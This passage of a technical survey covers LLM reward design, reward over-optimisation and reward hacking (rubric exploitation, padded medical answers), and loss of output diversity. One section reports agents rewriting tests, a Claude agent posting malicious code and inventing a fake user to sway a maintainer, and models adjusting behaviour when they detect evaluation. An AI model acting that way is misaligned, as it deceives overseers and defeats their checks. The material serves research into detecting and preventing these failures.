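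They next tried to improve the judge by changing its instructions. Opus compared its own critiques with Qwen's and wrote rubrics to bring the weaker judge's assessments closer to its own. The researchers tested 20 candidate rubrics, kept the three that produced the closest agreement with Opus, and repeated the process when the stories stopped improving. This recovered up to 35% of the gain, nearly all of it in the first round.

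Changing the judge's weights worked much better. Ye and Benton fine-tuned Qwen to write critiques and scores like Opus's, trained the policy against this judge for several hundred steps, and then collected new critiques of the latest stories to update the judge again.

| Source of the reward | Share of gain recovered | Approximate points | Expert judgements needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.1 | 100% | 39 | More than 100,000 |
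| Qwen3-8B with Opus's instructions | 8% | 3 | None in training, some to choose when to stop |
| Qwen3-8B with improved rubrics | Up to 35% | 14 | About 3,000 |
| Qwen3-8B retrained on critiques, smaller datasets | About 80% | 31 | Up to 20 times fewer than direct training |
| Qwen3-8B retrained on critiques, largest dataset | 100% | 39 | 3 times fewer than direct training |

The judges needed written feedback. A judge trained only to predict Opus's scores stopped being useful within 200 steps of each update, even with as many stories as the largest dataset contained. A judge trained on critiques alone did as well as one trained on the same number of critiques with scores. A score of 62 could have many explanations, but a critique identifies what is wrong with the story. Fresh feedback also mattered. When the researchers restarted the policy from the beginning, judges from later rounds recovered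 the full gain, but a judge that had seen only the starting model's text did not.

The method also worked on a second task, in which Claude Haiku 4.5 planned experiments for AI safety research. Training on an expert model's scores added 18 points, and training on a retrained judge's scores produced the same gain with a tenth of the expert judgements. The untrained judge's scores produced 39% of the gain, a much larger share than on the first task.

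All these scores reflect a language model's preferences rather than readers'. Opus set the standard during training and also marked the test stories, so the policy may have learned habits that Opus rewards but people would not enjoy. A small model might also find a human expert's opinions harder to imitate than another language model's. Each method had only one or two training runs, although the differences between methods were larger than the variation between runs. The experiment is good evidence that written feedback can produce more improvement from a limited amount of judgement, but it doesn't show that readers would prefer the stories.

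### Writing experiments with human judges

Li and colleagues built a judge from more than 4,000 pairs of story continuations in which professional screenwriters had chosen the better one. Another language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, generated explanations for the choices, and the researchers kept only those that led to the screenwriters' choice whichever continuation came first. They fine-tuned the judge on these explanations, then trained it further with reinforcement learning, rewarding it for correct verdicts. On 500 new pairs, the judge agreed with screenwriters 68% of the time, compared with 60% for Gemini and 54%, barely above chance, for an ordinary Bradley–Terry reward model.

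They then used the judge as the reward for a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model that had already been fine-tuned, with supervision, on passages from published novels. On 300 new prompts, human annotators preferred the trained model's stories to the starting model's in 72.4% of cases and the starting model's in 17.5%, and the rest were ties. They preferred the trained model's stories to Gemini 2.5 Pro's in 59.1% of cases and Gemini's in 25.4%. The better judge accounted for part of the improvement, since the model won 62.7% of comparisons with an otherwise identical version trained with the Bradley–Terry reward. A judge that is wrong about a third of the time can still help if its mistakes don't all favour the same features, because training averages over thousands of verdicts.

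*Writer-R1* (Zhao, Zu and colleagues, 2026) used rubrics for a wider range of writing, from business documents to fiction. For each request, a language model proposed 15 to 20 qualities that a good answer should have, merged them into five to eight, and described what each level of performance looks like. The model being trained received the request along with this rubric, which was also used to grade its answer. For each of 15,000 requests, a larger model wrote five answers, and the researchers fine-tuned the smaller model on the best one. They then trained it with reinforcement learning on about 4,000 more requests.

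Their smaller model, with four billion parameters, improved from 0.681 to 0.863 on the benchmark WritingBench, which a language model grades. Most of that 0.182 gain came from fine-tuning with rubrics, which brought the score to 0.816. Reinforcement learning added the remaining 0.047, and it added the same amount when a simpler procedure produced the rubrics. Four human experts also graded answers without knowing which model had written them, and the smaller model's average rose from 0.546 before any training to 0.708 after all of it. The experts didn't grade the intermediate model, so their scores don't measure how much reinforcement learning contributed.

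The table sets these rewards beside text metrics and reward models.

| Reward | What it measures | Cost | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text metric (BLEU, ROUGE) | Words shared with a reference text | Very low once references exist | Credits broken sentences, penalises good paraphrases |
| Reward model | Which answer raters would probably prefer | Often tens of thousands of comparisons, then little per answer | Favours length, misjudges unfamiliar text |
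| Answer matching | Whether the final answer is correct | Very low, but needs problems with known answers | Accepts faulty reasoning, rejects unusual notation |
| Program tests | Whether code works on chosen inputs | Writing good tests and running the code | Accepts code that fails on other inputs |
| Format or language check | Whether the text has the required form | Very low | Ignores the content |
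| Judge scoring one text | The judge's overall opinion | One model call per grading | Noisy marks, reflects the judge's own taste |
| Judge comparing two texts | Which text the judge prefers | One call per pair, or two to test both orders | Favours a position, ignores the size of the difference |
| Rubric | Weighted share of listed criteria met | A rubric for each prompt and up to one call per criterion | Credits criteria only partly met, ignores what the list omits |
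| Judge retrained on critiques | An expert's opinion, as the judge has learned it | Thousands of written critiques | Becomes outdated as the policy changes |

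## When the reward rises and the text gets worse

The reward used in training is nearly always a proxy reward, a number that stands in for the quality people want. Early in training, a rising proxy reward usually means better text. Over-optimisation is training past the point where this holds, and reward hacking is earning reward through the proxy's errors. In an early case, reported by Paulus and colleagues, summaries gained ROUGE points from broken sentences. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) traces the problem to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being good once it becomes a target.

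### Why search finds a reward's errors

Suppose the quality of a model's answers follows a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and a reward model gives 99% of the answers a score equal to their quality. The other 1% cite impressive studies that don't exist. Their quality is −2, but the reward model gives them a 6. The table shows the results when best-of-n picks the highest-scoring answer.

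| Answers sampled | Chance of picking an overrated answer | Average proxy reward | Average quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.06 | −0.02 |
| 10 | 10% | 1.97 | 1.20 |
| 100 | 63% | 4.72 | −0.35 |
| 1,000 | Over 99.9% | 6.00 | −2.00 |

This reward model would be 99% accurate on a test of random answers. But it gives top scores to the 1% it misjudges, so a search for the highest score finds them. Reinforcement learning reaches them over many rounds, because every overrated rollout gets a large advantage.

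Some errors only slow the improvement. If the error is random noise, independent of quality, and both follow bell curves, then among texts whose proxy reward is $s$ above average, quality is above average by

$$s \cdot \frac{\text{Var}(\text{quality})}{\text{Var}(\text{quality}) + \text{Var}(\text{error})}$$

When the reward model's errors vary as much as quality does, half of the apparent gain is real, and quality still never falls as the proxy reward rises. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) derive this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* and conclude that the declines they observed must have another cause. They attribute them mainly to text unlike the reward model's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, for example, the reward model may keep giving higher scores to longer answers well past the length that helps a reader.

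### Measuring the rise and fall

Tracking over-optimisation with human judges is expensive because each measurement needs many new judgements. Gao and colleagues instead used a "gold" reward model, a six-billion-parameter model from the InstructGPT project. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, with the higher-scoring answer in each pair always marked as preferred. They used most of these labels to train proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy, using either best-of-n or PPO without a KL penalty, and scored the results with the gold model.

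The gold score rose at first and later fell. To describe the curve, Gao and colleagues used $d$, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and set the starting model's gold score to 0. Two formulas fitted well:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

Each method has its own fitted constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$, and this $\beta$ is unrelated to the KL penalty coefficient. Roughly, $\alpha$ is the rate of improvement and $\beta$ is the strength of the effect that eventually reverses it. For best-of-n, the slope is $\alpha - 2\beta d$, which is zero at the peak, so the peak is at $d = \alpha/(2\beta)$ and its height is $\alpha^2/(4\beta)$. For reinforcement learning, the slope is $\alpha - \beta - \beta \log d$, so the peak is at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ and its height is $\beta$ times that distance. The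 table gives these values for invented constants.

| | Best-of-n (α = 1, β = 0.2) | Reinforcement learning (α = 0.6, β = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| Distance $d$ at the peak | 2.5 | 7.39 |
| KL divergence at the peak | 6.25 nats | 55 nats |
| Gold score at the peak | 1.25 | 1.48 |
| KL divergence at which the whole gain is gone | 25 nats | 403 nats |

These constants reproduce two of the experiment's findings. Reinforcement learning moved much further from the starting model than best-of-n did for the same improvement, and it reached a higher peak. By the usual approximation, best-of-n reaches 6.25 nats by choosing from about 1,400 answers but would need about 200 billion to reach 25 nats, so it is unlikely to lose its whole gain in practice. Reinforcement learning doesn't have this practical limit, because each round starts from the policy that the last round produced.

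Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 samples, then tested it on up to 60,000. Larger proxy models did better. For reinforcement learning, $\alpha$ barely depended on the proxy's size, but $\beta$ fell steadily as the proxy grew. In the example, lowering $\beta$ from 0.2 to 0.16 raises the peak gold score from 1.48 to 2.50 and moves the peak from 55 to 245 nats. Training proxies on more comparisons also helped, although those trained on fewer than about 2,000 were hardly better than chance. A policy with six billion parameters gained less than the smaller policy because it started out better, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence.

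Because the gold model stands in for people, the experiment measures only how far the proxy departs from that model's labels and leaves out any difference between the labels and what people want. Later work suggests that the pattern extends beyond these models. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning curve also fits DPO and similar methods. Correcting for length did not stop the decline and may have made it worse. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. Their formula, which includes the amount of preference data, explained 97% to 99% of the variation in their results.

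### When a policy exploits its judge

Mahmoud and colleagues tested whether rubrics, which divide quality into explicit criteria, are harder to exploit than a single score. They trained a seven-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with GRPO on about 12,500 medical prompts and, separately, on about 19,800 science prompts. In each field, GPT-4o-mini judged one run and the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B judged another. A panel of three stronger models that played no part in training (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) graded the same answers on the same rubrics.

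Every 25 steps, the researchers took the criteria that the training judge had started to credit since the last check and calculated the share, by rubric weight, that all three panel members rejected. Counting only new credits separates what the model learns in training from what it already did at the start. Requiring all three to reject a credit makes the figures conservative.

| Field | Training judge | Share of new credits the panel rejected |
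|---|---|---|
| Medicine | GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% |
| Science | GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Medicine | GPT-OSS-120B | 15% to 21%, with no upward trend |
| Science | GPT-OSS-120B | 19% to 28%, with no upward trend |

By the end of training with the weak judge, the medical policy was mostly learning to earn undeserved credit. Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed the same pattern. HealthBench scores confirmed that the answers got worse. The policy trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the one trained with the strong judge was still improving at the end.

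A language model sorted all 53,447 undeserved credits into three groups of similar size. The examples in the table are invented.

| Judge's mistake | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Credits a criterion when the answer meets only part of it | 36.0% | The criterion asks for the dose and the daily maximum, and the answer gives only the dose |
| Treats something unstated as if the answer had stated it | 34.6% | The criterion asks for a warning not to drive, and the answer says only that the drug causes drowsiness |
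| Accepts a loose match | 29.4% | The criterion asks for a kidney function test, and the answer recommends "blood tests" |

The weak judge made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the strong one, but the proportions were nearly the same for both and stayed stable during training.

Mahmoud and colleagues also found a warning sign that needs no outside judge. They put the rubric $c$ in the prompt, had the policy write ten answers $y$ to each question $x$, and measured how much less likely the same policy was to write those answers without the rubric:

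$$\Delta = \text{average of } \frac{\log p_\theta(y \mid x) - \log p_\theta(y \mid x, c)}{|y|}$$

The gap $\Delta$ is normally negative. It approaches zero as the policy learns to write, without seeing the rubric, what it would write if it could see it. In all four runs, $\Delta$ had a correlation of 0.91 to 0.97 with the panel's score and peaked within 100 steps of it. With the weak judge, $\Delta$ levelled off or fell midway through training, while the training reward kept rising until the end or nearly the end.

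### When the rubric itself is incomplete

A stronger judge fixes only part of the problem. Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel compare answers from the medical policy trained with the strong judge and from its starting model. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubrics, but preferred the starting model on 78.4% when it didn't. On a seven-point scale, the trained model gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness.

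The likely reason is that the rubrics mainly rewarded answers for what they included. Criteria for including something carried 90.2% of the weight, and criteria for being correct or avoiding a fault carried 8.6%. It is easy to list the facts an answer should include but hard to list every way it could mislead or ramble. During training, the share of inclusion criteria that the answers met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of correctness and fault criteria they met fell slightly, from 51.6% to 49.6%. Answers grew longer and contained more false claims. This evidence is correlational, and each configuration had only one training run.

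Judges without a rubric are not neutral either. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) repeated the comparison with four-billion-parameter Qwen3 models and two other judges. In medicine, both judges preferred the untrained model, in 66% and 94% of pairs. In science, one judge preferred the untrained model in 1% of pairs and the other in 90%. On writing tasks, both nearly always preferred the trained model. By this test, training on rubrics can improve writing. The harm is clearest in medicine, where an extra paragraph can make urgent advice easy to miss.

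### Stopping early and penalising drift

If quality peaks and then falls during training, the obvious remedy is to use the checkpoint saved at the peak. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained an eight-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on medical rubrics and had a stronger judge grade it on a separate benchmark every 20 steps. The stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240, then averaged 28.2% over steps 400 to 600. The training judge's score climbed to 72%. In science, the stronger judge's score fell from 67.5% near step 200 to about 46% at step 600.

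Early stopping would have prevented both declines, but it requires a trustworthy measure of quality during training, and the stronger judge cost about 20 times as much as the training judge. Quality can also peak too early for stopping there to be useful. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* measured "appropriateness" with physician-written criteria not used in training, such as whether an answer states an emergency referral clearly. In one set of medical runs, appropriateness fell from 55.8% to 35.9% within the first 50 steps.

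A KL penalty has much the same effect as early stopping. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, the penalty stopped the policy's movement sooner but, whatever its size, did not improve the gold score at a given distance from the starting point. They warn that this result may depend on their training settings. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, a penalty with a coefficient of 0.04 restored appropriateness only because the policy barely learned anything.

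The formula for the penalised optimum shows why. If a reward model overrates a text by 0.5 and the penalty coefficient is 0.1, the optimal policy makes that text $e^{5}$, or about 148, times too likely relative to correctly scored texts. Raising the coefficient to 1 reduces the factor to about 1.6, but it shrinks real improvements in the same way. A KL penalty can keep a policy away from text that the starting model would almost never write, such as gibberish that happens to score well. It protects much less against habits that the starting model already has, such as padding and unnecessary warnings, because they can become more common with little divergence.

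### Fresh feedback and several judges

Gao and colleagues also used their curve to estimate the benefit of retraining the reward model on new judgements as the policy changes. If training covers a distance $d$ in $k$ equal stages, each with a new reward model, the gold score is

$$k \cdot \frac{d}{k}\Big(\alpha - \beta \log \frac{d}{k}\Big) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d) + \beta d \log k$$

With the invented constants above, four stages would raise the gold score at 55 nats from 1.48 to 3.53. This is optimistic, because that result depends on the constants staying the same in every stage and the distances adding up. The same calculation also gives unlimited gains as the stages get shorter, which is impossible. Still, the story-writing experiment by Ye and Benton supports the principle, since judges retrained on fresh critiques recovered gains that an unchanged judge did not.

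New feedback helps less if it misses the same things as the old feedback. Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Eat Your Precision*, tested a method that compares the policy's answers with the starting model's at every step, then adds new criteria. GPT-5.4, judging without a rubric, preferred the trained model to its starting model on 10.6% of medical prompts, compared with 3.1% when training used fixed rubrics. Most of the reward still came from covering more points.

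Developers can also combine several reward models in an ensemble, for example by using the lowest of their scores. If each of three models wrongly gives a certain kind of text a high score 10% of the time and their errors are independent, all three do so together only 0.1% of the time. If they all make the same errors, the ensemble gives no protection. Mahmoud and colleagues found a nearly identical mix of mistakes in a weak and a strong judge, which is a reason to expect shared errors. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* cites earlier work in which ensembles reduced reward hacking without eliminating it. Ensembles also take more compute, because every extra model has to score every rollout.

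### Changing what the rubric rewards

Yang and colleagues' Rubric Dropout gets some of the benefit of an ensemble from a single judge. At each step, the training program ignores a random 30% to 50% of the rubric's criteria, using the same selection for all answers to a prompt so that their rewards stay comparable. A trick that satisfies one criterion, such as opening every answer with a summary to seem well organised, then earns no reward in many steps.

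| Eight-billion-parameter model, stronger judge's score | Best score | Average over steps 400 to 600 |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine, full rubric | 31.2% | 28.2% |
| Medicine, about half the criteria dropped | 31.5% | 30.1% |
| Science, full rubric | 67.5% | 50.4% |
| Science, about half the criteria dropped | 69.8% | 57.4% |

The best scores with and without dropout are close, so dropout mainly slows the later decline. In science, the model trained with dropout still lost more than 16 points after its peak. Dropping 60% of the criteria gave slightly worse late results than dropping none, though each setting had only one run. A developer who can find the peak and stop there gains little from dropout, but it adds almost no overhead and makes the choice of stopping point less critical.

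*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes the problem to rubrics that use a weighted sum, which lets a policy make up for missing the crucial decision by meeting several easy criteria. Before training, the researchers tested this by editing the model's answers to 300 medical cases. Naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9, and recommending a needless, risky test did not lower it at all. After training on this reward, the policy answered "My baby has a fever" with nearly 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for the case.

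Their redesign, ProRubric, sorts the criteria into two to five groups that follow the stages of a medical decision. An answer earns credit for a group only if it meets all of the group's criteria and avoids a stated failure, such as delaying urgent care. The table compares results for the four-billion-parameter model. Coverage is the score on detailed rubrics like those used in training.

| Reward | Coverage | Appropriateness |
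|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 26.6% | 54.1% |
| Weighted sum of criteria | 32.1% | 26.0% |
| Weighted sum, answers limited to half the length | 30.4% | 27.1% |
| Same criteria, grouped without rewriting | 33.8% | 34.9% |
| One overall mark from a judge that reads the whole rubric | 34.9% | 36.7% |
| ProRubric | 35.0% | 36.8% |

Shorter answers barely helped, so length alone does not explain the damage. ProRubric recovered over a third of the lost appropriateness, but in medicine one overall mark did just as well without any redesign. This agrees with Gunjal and colleagues' finding that an overall mark worked better than adding up criteria. Every trained model in the table still scored far below the untrained one on appropriateness. Scores for groups of criteria are still added together, so the policy can still raise its reward by writing more.

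Developers can also look for loopholes in a rubric before training starts. In *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), one language model writes bad answers that earn full marks, and another revises the rubric to catch them. In their example, a rubric checks only whether the answer names Paris as the capital of France, so an answer that also places Paris in Asia gets full marks. Over several rounds, the rubrics' accuracy at picking the preferred answer from a pair rose from 70% to 77%. The model being trained may still find loopholes that the first model missed.

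Ryu and colleagues add the missing half of the objective. They split each answer into sentences and define precision as the share that are both factually correct and necessary for meeting the rubric. The reward combines precision $P$ with the rubric score $C$:

$$R = \frac{2PC}{P + C}$$

An answer with a rubric score of 0.9 and a precision of 0.1 earns 0.18, while one with 0.5 for both earns 0.5, so covering everything no longer makes up for padding. The researchers trained the same seven-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model that Mahmoud and colleagues used, and GPT-5.4 judged its answers to medical prompts.

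| Reward | Rubric score | Precision | Win rate over the starting model | Average length in characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 22.6% | 46.6% | | 2,432 |
| Rubric only | 35.7% | 25.5% | 3.1% | 9,195 |
| Rubric plus general criteria for necessity and correctness | 37.6% | 27.6% | 4.3% | 8,457 |
| Judge's overall preference over the starting model's answer | 27.5% | 47.5% | 65.4% | 3,584 |
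| Rubric and precision | 32.5% | 53.2% | 68.0% | 3,533 |

This remedy produced the largest improvement, and it was the only one here that kept most of the rubric gain while producing answers the judge preferred to the starting model's. Telling the judge to value necessity and correctness did almost nothing, because two more criteria carry little weight in a long list. Rewarding the judge's overall preference produced nearly the same win rate but covered fewer of the rubric's points. Language models made all these judgements, so a test with human readers could change the ranking. Precision is also a proxy, so a policy could learn to write sentences that merely look necessary. The definition suits factual answers better than stories, where a sentence may be valuable without meeting any listed requirement.

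### Why safety researchers care

Padded medical answers are a mild form of a problem that grows more serious as models act on their own. Wang and colleagues describe a progression from surface features, such as length and flattery, to agents that rewrite the tests meant to check their work. Paul Christiano, who helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, discussed the problem in the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reports the concern that training rewards models for scoring highly rather than for helping, and that they are learning to exploit the grading. Christiano's example was a Claude agent that posted malicious code during a safety evaluation, then invented a second user to persuade a human maintainer to accept it. In another lecture, covered in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026), Christiano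 said that models can recognise a test and already adjust their behaviour to what they infer the evaluator wants.

A model can hack its reward without any such awareness. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, distinguishes reward hacking from reward seeking, in which a model reasons about what will score well and acts on the answer. A policy can learn to pad its answers without any notion of a reward, because padded rollouts earned higher advantages. A reward-seeking model may behave well as long as it expects a grader to catch cheating, so its good test results are weaker evidence of how it will behave elsewhere.

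Penalising the hacks a monitor detects can also backfire, because the policy may learn hacks the monitor misses. In *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*, Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) confine what the model learns from detected hacks to a separate set of weights, which they delete after training. This also removed some undetected hacks, but only in small models with simple monitors. In Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (2026), Christiano expects better graders and fixes for reward hacks to help for the next few generations of models, but he gives no single current approach more than a 50% chance of keeping a superintelligent system under control.

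## Loss of variety and forgetting of old skills

Even when the reward is accurate, a policy that drifts from the starting model may keep writing one good answer where the starting model would have written several. It may also get worse at tasks that weren't part of the training.

### How one good answer crowds out another

Entropy measures how widely a model spreads its probability over possible answers:

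$$H = -\sum_y p_\theta(y \mid x) \log p_\theta(y \mid x)$$

A model that always writes the same answer has an entropy of zero. Two equally likely answers give 0.69 nats, a 90–10 split gives 0.33 and a 99–1 split gives 0.06. Entropy falls when a model stops writing wrong answers, so a fall is not always bad. The harmful case is mode collapse, in which the model concentrates on one or a few answers and drops others that are just as good.

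Suppose answers A and B are both correct and C is wrong. The model writes A 20% of the time, B 20% and C 60%, and a group of four rollouts contains A, A, B and C. Under GRPO, each correct rollout has an advantage of +0.58 and the wrong one has −1.73. The update reinforces A twice and B once, so a single large step with a learning rate of 1 raises A to 30% and B to 26%. On average, the next group will then contain more copies of A than of B.

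A's lead over B then tends to grow. If each answer has its own score, the average REINFORCE update raises A's score relative to B's in proportion to $(p_A - p_B)(1 - \bar{R})$, where $\bar{R}$ is the average reward. The table shows the effect of these average updates, applied in very small steps without a KL penalty. A starts three times as likely as B, and the updates stop when C falls to 1%. The last row shows an equally accurate policy that keeps the original ratio of A to B.

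| Policy | A (correct) | B (correct) | C (wrong) | Entropy | KL from the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 30% | 10% | 60% | 0.90 | 0 |
| After training | 95% | 4% | 1% | 0.22 | 1.02 |
| Original balance kept | 74% | 25% | 1% | 0.61 | 0.86 |

Training makes A 24 times as likely as B, although both earn the same reward. In a real language model, the same weights produce every answer, so the effect can be weaker or stronger.

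### When the best policy is itself narrow

A KL penalty does not necessarily solve the problem. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, studied the penalised optimum, the policy that perfect training would reach. The normalising constant cancels when one compares two answers, which leaves

$$\log \frac{p^*(y_1 \mid x)}{p^*(y_2 \mid x)} = \log \frac{p_{\text{ref}}(y_1 \mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y_2 \mid x)} + \frac{R(x,y_1) - R(x,y_2)}{\beta}$$

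If the two rewards are equal, the last term is zero and the answers keep the ratio they had in the reference model. This is usually the case with checkable answers. If the reference model writes one correct proof a thousand times as often as another, the optimal policy does too, and changing $\beta$ does not change that ratio.

Unequal rewards cause a different problem, because a low $\beta$ magnifies small gaps between them, as it does with the preferences of a majority of raters. For example, the reference model might write two answers equally often, with rewards of 1 and 0.9. At $\beta = 0.001$, a value that GX-Chen and colleagues describe as common, the optimal policy is about $10^{43}$ times as likely to write the first answer as the second. It would practically never write the second, even though a gap of 0.1 may be only noise in the reward model.

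*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) seems to contradict this because it proves that the KL penalty prevents mode collapse. The proof shows that if the reference model gives every answer a nonzero probability, the optimum does too, but that probability could still be $10^{-43}$. Both results follow from the same formula, and they conflict only if "collapse" means the same thing in each.

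GX-Chen and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-3B to produce a random number, either 1 or 2, with a reward of 1 for either number in the right format. They tried many values of $\beta$ and several random seeds. With the ordinary penalty, all but one run ended with the model producing only one number, usually 1, which the starting model already preferred. The optimal policy would have kept the starting model's balance between the two numbers, so repeated updates favouring the more common answer probably also contributed. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also attributes the pressure towards a single answer to maximising average reward, and a KL penalty opposes that pressure without removing it.

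Researchers disagree about how much the direction of the KL divergence matters. Penalised training minimises the reverse KL, which averages over the policy's own answers, so omitting some of the optimum's answers raises it only a little. The forward KL averages over the optimum's answers, so the same omissions raise it much more. In *Beyond Mode Collapse*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) regard the reverse KL as the root cause of collapse. GX-Chen and colleagues argue that a sufficiently flexible model would match the same target whichever direction training minimised, so the shape of the target matters more.

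A real model may be unable to represent the ideal policy, one that is always right and still varied. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) analyses this case. Suppose the model can represent either a varied policy that is right 98% of the time and is 1 nat from the reference model, or a narrow policy that is always right and is 5 nats away. Each policy's score is its accuracy minus $\beta$ times its distance from the reference model. At $\beta = 0.1$ the varied policy scores 0.88 and the narrow one only 0.50. At $\beta = 0.001$ the narrow policy scores higher, at 0.995 against 0.979. With a very small penalty, training can therefore collapse the model to the narrow policy for a slight gain in accuracy.

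### Where variety disappears

Kirk and colleagues found in 2024 that reinforcement learning from human feedback made a model's answers more alike, both for a single prompt and across prompts. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, examined which stage of training causes this. They used the seven-billion-parameter Olmo 3 models, whose developers published a copy after every stage. Each copy wrote 16 answers to every prompt in 15 tasks. To measure variety, they used a separate model to convert the answers into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then calculated the average distance between the lists.

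The Think models were fine-tuned on about 2.3 million worked solutions by two teacher models, then went through DPO and reinforcement learning. The Instruct models started from the fine-tuned Think model, trained on examples from a wider range of sources, and then went through the same two stages. The RL-Zero models went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning. The table shows changes as percentages of the base model's variety.

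| Models | Change at SFT | Change at DPO | Change at reinforcement learning | Variety kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | | | −7 | 93% |

Most of the loss came before reinforcement learning. The size of each later drop depended on how much variety was left, and the Think models had little. But reinforcement learning still caused some large drops that are not visible in the averages. On school mathematics problems, it reduced the Instruct model's variety by an amount equal to 37% of the base model's. RL-Zero's high figure also came with weaker results. Its versions solved 50% to 61% of those problems, compared with 93% for the final Think model.

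*I've Seen How This Goes* (2026) reports a different pattern in the older OLMo 2 model with seven billion parameters, where variety fell at every stage, including reinforcement learning. That experiment covered 300 prompts with ten answers each and used a different measure of variety, so the two results are not directly comparable. Both results indicate that SFT narrows a model's answers. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* reaches the same conclusion and finds that the trade-off is worse in larger models.

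Some of the lost variety consisted of mistakes. When Karouzos and colleagues compared only correct answers, 83% of the decline in variety remained on a test of following instructions, and 57% to 64% remained in mathematics. On two programming tests, only 38% and less than 10% remained, so most of the variety lost there was among faulty programs, which matters little to programmers.

Stories are harder to judge this way, because no single story is correct. The base model wrote 6.9 kinds of story per prompt, by a measure that roughly counts the distinct answers among 16 samples, and the final Think and Instruct models wrote about 2.6. A language model judge chose the final models' stories over the base model's more than 97% of the time. The wording of the Think model's stories became more varied while their meanings became more similar, so a test that counts distinct phrases would have missed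 the loss.

### Training for variety

Sampling at a higher temperature cannot easily restore ideas that training has made very rare. Several methods therefore change the training objective. GX-Chen and colleagues give a bonus to good answers that the reference model seldom writes. If $z$ is the good answer in the batch with the highest reference probability, every other good answer $y$ earns

$$R(x,z) + \beta \log \frac{p_{\text{ref}}(z \mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

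With A at 30%, B at 10% and $\beta = 0.1$, B's bonus is 0.11, which makes A and B equally likely at the optimum. In the random-number test, many runs with this bonus produced 1 and 2 almost equally often.

The benefit was less clear for creative questions. GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B with a reward model and tested it on separate prompts. The number of functionally distinct answers rose from 3.88 with an ordinary leave-one-out method to 4.14 or 4.62 with the bonus, depending on the direction of the KL penalty. Distance in meaning between answers barely changed, from 0.192 without the bonus to 0.186 or 0.193 with it. The starting model scored 0.220.

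*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* proposes a related correction that divides each outcome's reward by its current probability. If correct answers normally get a reward of 1, one that the policy writes 30% of the time would get 3.3, and one that it writes 10% of the time would get 10. The rarer answer appears a third as often but gets three times the reward, so the more common answer no longer has an advantage.

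Li and colleagues add a distribution-matching term to GRPO. For each group of rollouts, they calculate target shares in proportion to $\exp(R/\alpha)$, where $R$ is the reward and $\alpha$ is a constant. They then penalise the squared difference between these shares and the relative weights the policy gives the rollouts. If two rollouts get a reward of 1, a third gets 0 and $\alpha = 0.5$, the targets are 47%, 47% and 6%, so the penalty discourages the policy from dropping either successful solution. The term covers only rollouts in the group, so it can't bring back a solution that the policy no longer samples.

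They tested the method on problems such as finding short routes, where many solutions are valid but few are close to the best. Solution quality relative to a strong reference solution rose from 40.1% with GRPO to 43.9%, and from 38.4% to 43.1% when the problems were given as images. Mathematics scores rose by 2%. These results are consistent with the policy exploring more, but they measure solution quality, so they are only indirect evidence of variety.

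*Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) introduces mode-conditioned training, which rewards variety directly. The training program tells the model which of six numbered roles to take, and the model writes one answer in each. An answer earns a bonus for how much it differs in meaning from the most similar of the other five. It gets this bonus only if a reward model scores it above a threshold based on five answers from the starting model. Without the threshold, the model could earn the bonus by writing nonsense.

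The researchers trained Qwen3-8B on 10,000 prompts. The table shows the model's results when it answers without a reasoning stage. Each benchmark has its own quality scale.

| Task | Variety before | Variety after | Quality before | Quality after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-ended requests (NoveltyBench) | 0.224 | 0.470 | 4.58 | 5.47 |
| Scientific hypotheses (HypoBench) | 0.144 | 0.547 | 4.03 | 3.80 |
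| Ideas for future papers (PreScience) | 0.155 | 0.176 | 4.25 | 3.96 |

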